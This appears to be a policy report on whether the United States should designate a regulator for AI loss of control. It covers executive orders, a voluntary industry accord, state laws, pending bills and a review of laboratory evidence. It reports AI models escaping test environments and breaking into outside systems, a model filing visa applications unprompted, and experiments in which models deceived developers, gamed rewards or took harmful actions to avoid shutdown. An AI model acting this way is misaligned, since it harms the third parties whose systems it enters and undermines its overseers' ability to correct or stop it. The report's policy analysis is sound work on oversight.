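# Should the United States Name a Regulator for AI Loss of Control Before the Risk Is Demonstrated?

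## Who is responsible for AI loss of control in the United States now

AI loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. It ranges from a brief deviation to a permanent loss. As of December 2026, no federal agency has a legal duty to prevent it or respond when it happens. Some federal bodies do related work, the leading companies have made voluntary promises about it, and three states have passed laws. People disagree about whether the federal government should make one body responsible now or wait for stronger evidence of danger.

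In one example from the summer of 2026, Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems. The tests were supposed to stay inside closed environments, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in four cases Claude models reached the open internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed test incidents in which their models went beyond the test environment.

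Loss of control means that an AI system does something neither its developer nor its user wanted. In misuse, the model does what its user wants. A criminal who has a model write malicious code is still in control of it, and the police have somebody to look for. Concern about loss of control centres on frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and on the frontier developers that train them. Most federal work on these models so far has dealt with misuse.

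In the United States, a regulator is a public body with a legal duty to oversee some activity and the powers to carry out that duty. Congress usually gives it both by statute. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground aircraft it finds unsafe. A statute can bind private companies, and it lasts until Congress changes it.

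A president can also assign responsibility by executive order. An order directs executive branch officials, but it cannot give them powers over private companies that the Constitution or Congress has not already granted, and the next president can cancel it. In October 2023, for example, President Biden used an order to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government, relying on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

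### Federal testing and Executive Order 14409

The federal body with the most relevant expertise is probably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Its staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. When the Commerce Department announced the new name, it told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control.

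An evaluator who works from that list mostly examines what a person could do with a model, which is separate from whether the model would stay within its instructions. CAISI's staff may study the latter, but they are not required to, and they cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The center also has no statute of its own, though a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives would give it one, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

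Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, gave the leading role to other agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses this process to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

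The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The two sides can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences. Akin Gump noted that an earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days of access. The final version also includes a clause stating that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

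The scheme is only partly voluntary, because developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency may or may not tell them the results. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked the administration to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access to frontier systems.

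The order does not use the terms "loss of control" or "alignment" (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend), and it does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part only through the director of NIST, whose office is one of several that the lead agencies consult. The most relevant passage, on crime, tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). That works when a person meant to break in, but if a model does so unprompted during a test, prosecutors have no obvious defendant.

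The order is still somewhat relevant to loss of control. A model that is good at hacking is also better able to escape a test environment, so the NSA's benchmark should measure part of the risk. But the benchmark measures only ability, so two models with the same score would get the same label even if one regularly ignored its instructions and the other never did.

A second directive from the same month, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, concerns the government's own use of AI. Akin Gump described its aim as faster adoption across defence and intelligence work. According to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon had already announced agreements in May with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. Adopting AI in government is a different task from overseeing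 what frontier developers build and run on their own premises.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Alignment entered federal policy in September 2026 as a promise by the companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

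Mascellino described the accord as four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
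- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord's wording about unintended access describes loss of control without using the term, and it followed a series of incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed since July. The accord goes further than the June order in describing the problem, but it is weaker than a regulation because it creates no legal requirement. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Reporting also stays inside the company, since the auditors' findings go to the board committee and none of the four layers includes a public official.

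The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials to discuss how to carry it out. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes. It should be possible to find out by February whether each company has hired an auditor, but the auditors' findings may take much longer to emerge, if they emerge at all.

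The officials at that meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. It is the closest thing the country has to an official body responsible for AI loss of control. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, listed the other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff.

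The Force first acted after a State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. It told AI companies to report any such rogue behaviour and correct it immediately, and its leaders added that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the order a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over the firms. Michael is to build the reporting system. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

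The warning seems to have little legal backing. Congress did not create the Force, and no statute lets it fine a company that stays silent or order one to switch off a model. Its members do have powers through their own agencies. Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive the public, and it might in principle sue a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored the accord. But Congress gave the commission that power to protect consumers, and such a case would depend mainly on what the company had told people rather than on how dangerous its model was.

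The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to complete a report on the risks and opportunities of AI that also determines the federal government's responsibility (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability"; the others are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and biosecurity and dual-use applications. So loss of control is now on a federal agenda, and the Force could recommend that some agency take charge of it.

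There are reasons to doubt that it will. The October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The administration has also proposed a national framework for AI legislation. One of the framework's aims is to promote innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. That aim would still allow the task to be given to an existing body.

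### State laws

So far, binding safety rules specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

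Unlike the June order, SB 53 explicitly covers loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If a model evades control but injures nobody, the developer may not have to report it unless it fits another category, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the catastrophic risk. Test incidents like those of the summer could easily fall outside the reporting requirements.

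New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster identified SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

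These duties are mainly to publish, to report and, in Illinois, to undergo an audit. They may not last. The White House framework would override state AI laws, and the House discussion draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years, though both are only proposals.

If a frontier model escaped its developer's control next week, nobody in the federal government would have the legal duty to take charge. The Force would expect the developer to notify it, but no federal statute requires that. The developer might have to report the incident to California within 15 days. CAISI could offer technical help, and the NSA might already know how well the model can hack.

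Candidates for regulating AI loss of control include CAISI, the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and a new agency, and people who want a regulator disagree about which to choose. This report addresses the separate question of whether Congress or the President should assign the duty now, while the evidence consists largely of laboratory results and limited incidents, or wait until someone has demonstrated the risk.

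## What designating a regulator could mean, from a named official to a power to stop models

People who argue about a loss-of-control regulator often mean different things by it. One person may picture an official to contact when a model escapes, while another pictures an agency that must approve every new model. They could agree about the official and disagree about the agency without realizing it.

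Designating a regulator could involve any of four kinds of authority. Responsibility means a named person must prepare for loss of control and answer for it if the preparations fail. Information powers let that person find out what is happening inside a company even if the company does not want to disclose it. Rule-making powers bind developers in advance, for instance by requiring a certain test before release. Emergency powers let an official stop an activity already under way.

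One body does not have to hold all four. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it can only recommend changes to aviation rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to make them.

### A ladder of six options

The options below run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Option | Law it needs | Cost to a developer | How to undo it |
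|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A named official and a response plan | An executive order | Almost none | A new order, which can take a day |
| 2. A statutory mandate for CAISI that names loss of control | An act of Congress, and money | Little, while testing stays voluntary | Repeal, an expiry date or a budget cut |
| 3. A recipient for mandatory incident reports | An act of Congress | Staff time, and legal risk if the company misjudges what to report | Repeal, though the government keeps what it has learned |
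| 4. Audits and minimum standards | An act of Congress, then agency rules | Auditors' fees, access for outsiders, changes to how the company works | A new rule-making, or repeal |
| 5. Orders to correct or halt a model | An act of Congress setting out the grounds and the appeals | Nothing until an order comes, then possibly a great deal | Each order can lapse, but the company does not get the lost time back |
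| 6. A licence before training or release | An act of Congress, and an agency able to judge each application | Delay to every model, including the safe ones | Repeal, after companies and officials have built their work around it |

A bill can skip rungs. Congress could create a power to halt models and no audits at all, for example.

The President could take the first step alone. A response plan would specify who contacts the developer, who warns the owners of any systems the model has entered, and who decides that the emergency is over. The Super Intelligence Force has senior officials who could write such a plan. The second step matters because CAISI's director now has little reason to assign scarce staff to loss of control.

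Compulsory reporting normally needs Congress, though President Biden's short-lived 2023 order reached the third rung without new legislation.

The government has also improvised something close to the fifth. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called this use of export controls unprecedented.

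That episode weakens the claim that Washington has no way to stop a model. But the worry was misuse. Export controls regulate who may have access to a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that is misbehaving on its developer's own computers.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, administration officials had also considered a mandatory licensing regime like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would need approval before releasing a frontier model.

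### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would reach the fifth rung on its own. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action since.

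The bill sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training. It must report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department.
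- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by the department, which reports at least every six months.

Like a licence, registration is required for a large developer to build or run a frontier model, but the bill gives the department no grounds for refusing a company that files its statement and pays the fee.

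The department could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would then have to amend the law to cover it. A July bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and define frontier models by how well they perform dangerous tasks, which avoids this problem. But a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it.

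Much of the FRONTIER Act depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping somebody make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or something like theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The thresholds apply to harm that officials foresee, so the government would not have to wait for it to happen.

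#### Incident reports and the missing definition

A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Failure to report could cost it up to $1 million a day.

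The July bill lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident and, unlike California's SB 53, does not require that anybody be hurt. An earlier House draft also had no harm requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it did not cover models that deceive their developers. The July bill does, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

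However, the bill does not appear to define "loss of control". Suppose a model in a hacking test gets onto the open internet and enters a stranger's server, as Claude models did this summer, and an engineer shuts it down an hour later. On a broad reading, the developer lost control when the model left the test environment, but a narrow reading would not count this as loss of control because the engineer could still switch the model off.

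Some details support the broad reading. The loss-of-control clause lacks the deception clause's exemption for certain tests. The reporting form must state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, which suggests the drafters had unreleased models in mind. A later section, on state laws, refers to loss of control over "a deployed model", so the drafters knew how to limit the phrase. A company's lawyers, who would have three days to decide, could still argue for the narrow reading.

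The department probably could not settle the matter by regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's rule-making authority as narrow, and the listed subjects do not include the meaning of "loss of control". Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident they must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different proposal for a federal framework. The paper also notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control. The bill could define a reportable AI incident in a few sentences, for instance by including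 any case in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set and reaches a system the developer does not own. Developing a method for evaluating loss of control will take research.

#### Emergency orders

The bill would give its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training, release or use inside the company. It would also apply to modified copies of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, to new models trained largely on its outputs.

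An order would normally begin as provisional, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

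A final order requires a written finding and the facts that support it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. A model could stay off for about 135 days before the first renewal. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Developers get some protection. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order, and the company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. But until the order is final, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a company with a strong factual case might have to wait through most of the 45 days.

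A harmless escape could require a report, but the Secretary could suspend the model only if officials foresaw catastrophic harm. A model that kept breaking into small companies' systems might never qualify for suspension. This seems a reasonable way to keep a drastic power rare, but it leaves the department with few ways to respond to incidents between harmless and catastrophic. It could order an extra assessment of a very large developer. For other developers, it could read the report and ask for any further details its regulations require, but it would have no general power to subpoena documents or question staff.

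The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It could rule out a repeat of June's export controls, depending on the reason the government gave for them.

#### State laws and the new under secretary

In exchange for federal oversight, states would lose the power to impose their own requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. They could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children, among other things. Lori Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. According to her office, the earlier House draft went further, and the consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause.

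The clause has no delayed start, but the department has 180 days to set up its reporting channel and large developers have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law as written, California could lose its incident reports months before the federal government was ready to receive any.

The bill would give most of the duties to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the assessors, and receive and review the incident reports. It creates this office only in a definition, which describes the Under Secretary as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The Senate would have no vote on the appointment. No other section establishes the office or gives it staff, and the bill authorises no money beyond a fee that pays for the register of developers.

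The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have given much of this work to CAISI. It would have written the center into law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and special hiring powers, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, also from Lori Trahan's office. The July bill gives officials more power than the June draft because it adds the emergency orders, but it gives them fewer resources.

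### The revised bill, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on 4 December that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It keeps the private assessors and the government's power to block dangerous models, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican lead on the earlier version, has not signed on, although Trahan has said the two are still talking. Only the earlier version, which overrides state law, therefore has bipartisan sponsors.

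The outline of the SAFE AI Act goes further, calling for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published it on 19 November, and Jacobs's office announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

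A discussion draft followed within two weeks. As Hashim and colleagues described it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. CAISI could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and maintain a certain level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research.

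That comes close to licensing, because a model that fails the standards could not go ahead. It is also the proposal most clearly about loss of control, since a company that hands its research to AI systems has fewer people who could notice when something goes wrong. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the rest would take effect after 18 months. The sponsors have not introduced the bill and are still asking for comments.

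Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposes licensing in the MONITOR Act. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the bill on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require approval before an advanced model is released and would have private assessors test the model. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

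Two other proposals from September are among the strongest. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A ban goes further than licensing, since a licensing agency can approve a system.

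The idea of a dedicated office predates this year's incidents. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

### Narrower bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a "kill switch" bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, which Roll Call reported include a loss of control. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

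The kill switch bill gives the power to a different department, Homeland Security, and ties it directly to loss of control. It also has a definition problem, because it leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write the rules on which companies, models and incidents count. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act as written, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could cancel some of Homeland Security's orders. To prevent that, the kill switch bill would have to refer expressly to the clause.

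S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would have the Department of Energy gather evidence by testing advanced AI systems, beginning within 90 days of enactment. The tests would estimate the chance of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and scheming, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before deploying their systems, whereas CAISI's testing is voluntary.

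The bill introduced in the U.S. Senate would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan would have to draw on the test results to recommend standards, certification, licensing and oversight structures. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive commentary from a research institute that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, pointed out that the options include a new agency and even nationalisation. The bill does not choose among them. It would suit people who want a regulator's design to be based on data, if a year is soon enough.

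The bill from the House Science Committee (2026) stays on the second rung. It would have the Commerce Department set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days, replacing "Standards" in CAISI's name with "Security". A later text from the committee, dated 22 June, gives the department three months to appoint a director, whose first listed duty is to evaluate and improve security measures. Establishing the center in law would make it harder for a president to abolish, but the center would be responsible for loss of control only if the listed duties included it.

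The Stop Rogue AI Act is more modest than its name suggests. The bill, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards and guidance for finding, monitoring and controlling AI agents. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the concern is agents already running on the networks of hospitals, utilities and other organisations, sometimes without the organisation's knowledge. The standards and guidance could limit the damage from an escaped model, but the bill would put no duty on the company that built the model.

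Another bill on the second rung, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to Representative Whitesides's office.

None of these bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on theirs that month. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Bills also expire with the Congress that considers them, and this one ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that, as Hashim and colleagues noted, Democrats will control, and Trump could still veto whatever it passes.

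### Are the low rungs regulation at all?

The first two levels, an official with a response plan and a center that tests models by agreement, give nobody legal power over developers. Regulation in the strict sense starts with mandatory reporting.

Some politicians see it this way. Lawler sponsored the standards for AI agents while warning that "we are not going to regulate ourselves into second place". The administration opposes new regulatory bodies, but its position would also allow the first two rungs.

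Companies sometimes follow official guidance that isn't legally binding because courts, insurers and government buyers treat it as the test of reasonable conduct. A testing center can also gain influence if customers start asking whether it has tested a model. Still, a developer can currently ignore CAISI's advice on loss of control without breaking federal law.

Much of the case for waiting rests on the harm of restricting companies on weak evidence, which has little force against a response plan that restricts nobody. Opponents of the more limited options need a different argument, and the usual one is that the regulator's powers will expand.

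### Will a small body grow?

One argument against naming an official is that the office's mission would grow. Officials who watch for a danger have reasons to find more of it, because their budgets and reputations depend on it. After each incident, Congress will find it easier to add powers to an existing office than to create a new one. Once companies and officials have adapted to those powers, almost nobody will campaign to remove them. By this reasoning, anyone who would reject licensing today should also oppose naming an official, because doing so makes licensing more likely.

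The bills offer some support for this. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill openly makes a testing programme the first stage of something larger. Jacobs has said that the SAFE AI Act will adapt as the technology changes, which could mean more powers as well as better-aimed ones. The June House draft gained emergency orders in less than two months.

But that last example also counts against the argument, because the powers grew while no regulator existed to ask for them, in the weeks when a series of AI systems broke out of their tests. Incidents may lead Congress to create stronger powers whether or not an office with few powers already exists. CAISI's history also counts against the argument, since a new administration narrowed the office's focus.

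Congress can also draft a regulator's mandate so that it grows more slowly. The June draft's provisions on CAISI would have expired after three years, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds to cover fewer companies, but does not let them expand its coverage. Congress could remove such limits later, but only by a vote. The prospect of growth seems a good reason to put an expiry date on a mandate, but a weak reason to refuse the mandate altogether.

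### Will a weak body offer false comfort?

The opposite complaint is that a body without powers could be worse than none. Voters and legislators would hear that somebody was in charge of AI loss of control and turn to other issues. Developers could cite their cooperation with the body as proof of good conduct. In a serious incident, the official would have a response plan and could contact companies, but could not make them comply.

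The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model but would never require the Secretary to do so. Only very large developers would have to hire assessors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A report from a smaller company would go to an under secretary who might have few staff to read it.

It is hard to know how much a minor office reassures people. The country has had a federal AI testing body since 2023, and members of both parties still introduced bills in 2026 to go further. A named official also gives critics someone to question. If a model escapes and the response goes badly, a congressional committee can summon the person responsible, whereas today it would first have to work out who that is.

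The false comfort of a weak regulator does more damage when that regulator replaces an existing safeguard. A response plan at Homeland Security would not affect California's reporting office, but a federal office that replaced it and then failed to open on time would leave the public with less protection than before. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal office had shown it could receive and review reports.

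## What would count as demonstrating the risk

Anyone who wants Congress to wait for a demonstration of the risk has to say what a demonstration would be. People in this debate seem to use at least four standards:

1. A dangerous tendency in the laboratory. Researchers build a test in which a model has a chance to deceive them or resist a shutdown, for example, and it does.
2. An unintended escape by a real system. A model gets outside the limits its developer set, although nobody wanted it to.
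3. Material harm. The model's actions cost somebody outside the company money, data, health or life.
4. A catastrophe, or a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the risk has been demonstrated, because they apply different standards. Someone who applies the laboratory standard could have considered it demonstrated in 2024, when researchers published several experiments in which models behaved deceptively. A standard that requires an escape was not met until the summer of 2026, and one that requires a catastrophe has not been met.

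Material harm also needs a threshold, because it can range from a stolen password to a week-long blackout. Most break-ins fall far below the FRONTIER Act's line for catastrophic risk, but they can still harm a company, for example by forcing it to rebuild its servers.

The catastrophe standard is a poor test for when to act. A regulator named after a recoverable disaster could still be useful, but one named after an irreversible loss of control would have nothing left to prevent. Few people would defend waiting that long, but anyone who dismisses each smaller incident because it was not a catastrophe is applying this standard in practice.

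### Degrees of loss of control

People also disagree about what "loss of control" covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales. One was severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The other was persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguished three degrees:

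- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The economic damage stays below the level at which the Department of Homeland Security treats something as a national-level event.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

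An escape that engineers end within days, with little damage, is a deviation. A catastrophe is bounded if people can recover from it and strict if they can't. So someone can truthfully say that AI loss of control has already happened, even though the strict kind has not.

Official definitions differ in the same way, as Stix and colleagues found. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, reserves "loss of control" for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". A model that breaks out of a test and gets switched off a week later meets the bill's definition but not the Singapore one. Read literally, the bill would also cover a shop's chatbot that offers a discount the shop had prohibited.

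*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition still. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which AI can reduce without escaping. The paper concludes that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. This definition may be useful for thinking about how much society depends on its technology, but it doesn't help Congress decide when to act, because the condition is already met.

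### What the laboratory studies show

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful review of the laboratory evidence. It covers 19 studies that tested for eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Some studies tested for more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all.

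Three of the authors scored each assessment separately on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model that seems to know it is in a test may only have memorised the questions.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. An experiment on persuasion might show that a model can win a debate but not that it can win somebody's trust over several months.
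- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", decided by majority. A single "insufficient" score made a study's finding "speculative". Two or more "reasonable" scores with no "insufficient" ones earned the label "highly plausible" if the study found the property and "highly implausible" if it did not. Most findings fell between these cases and got a "weakly" label. The studies of each property were then combined, and the verdicts were checked to see how they would change under stricter scoring.

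| Property | What a model with it would do | Verdict | With stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Plan and carry out long tasks on its own | Weakly plausible | Speculative |
| Autonomous replication | Copy itself to other computers and keep running | Speculative | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue a goal that fitted its training but not its real use | Weakly plausible | Speculative |
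| Persuasion | Change people's minds | Weakly plausible | Speculative |
| Reward hacking | Get a high score without doing the task as intended | Weakly plausible | Speculative |
| Self-preservation | Resist a shutdown | Weakly plausible | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Know what it is and whether it is in a test | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Create false beliefs to get what it is after | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |

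The authors call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". The label describes how good the evidence is and which way it points, and is not a probability. They did not combine the eight properties into an overall estimate, because nobody knows which combination would be enough for a model to escape human control.

The evidence on self-preservation shows why the verdicts are weak. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models into invented crises in which a model faced a shutdown, and some models took harmful actions to avoid it. But the scenarios gave the model no other way to keep its goal, so the models may have been solving a puzzle or playing a part rather than trying to survive. Many of the deception experiments have a similar problem, because the researchers gave the model a goal and strongly encouraged it to pursue that goal.

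No study received a "reasonable" score for external validity. Only one, Phuong and colleagues (2025), was strong enough to earn a "highly" label, and it counted as evidence against the risk because the models failed its tests of situational awareness.

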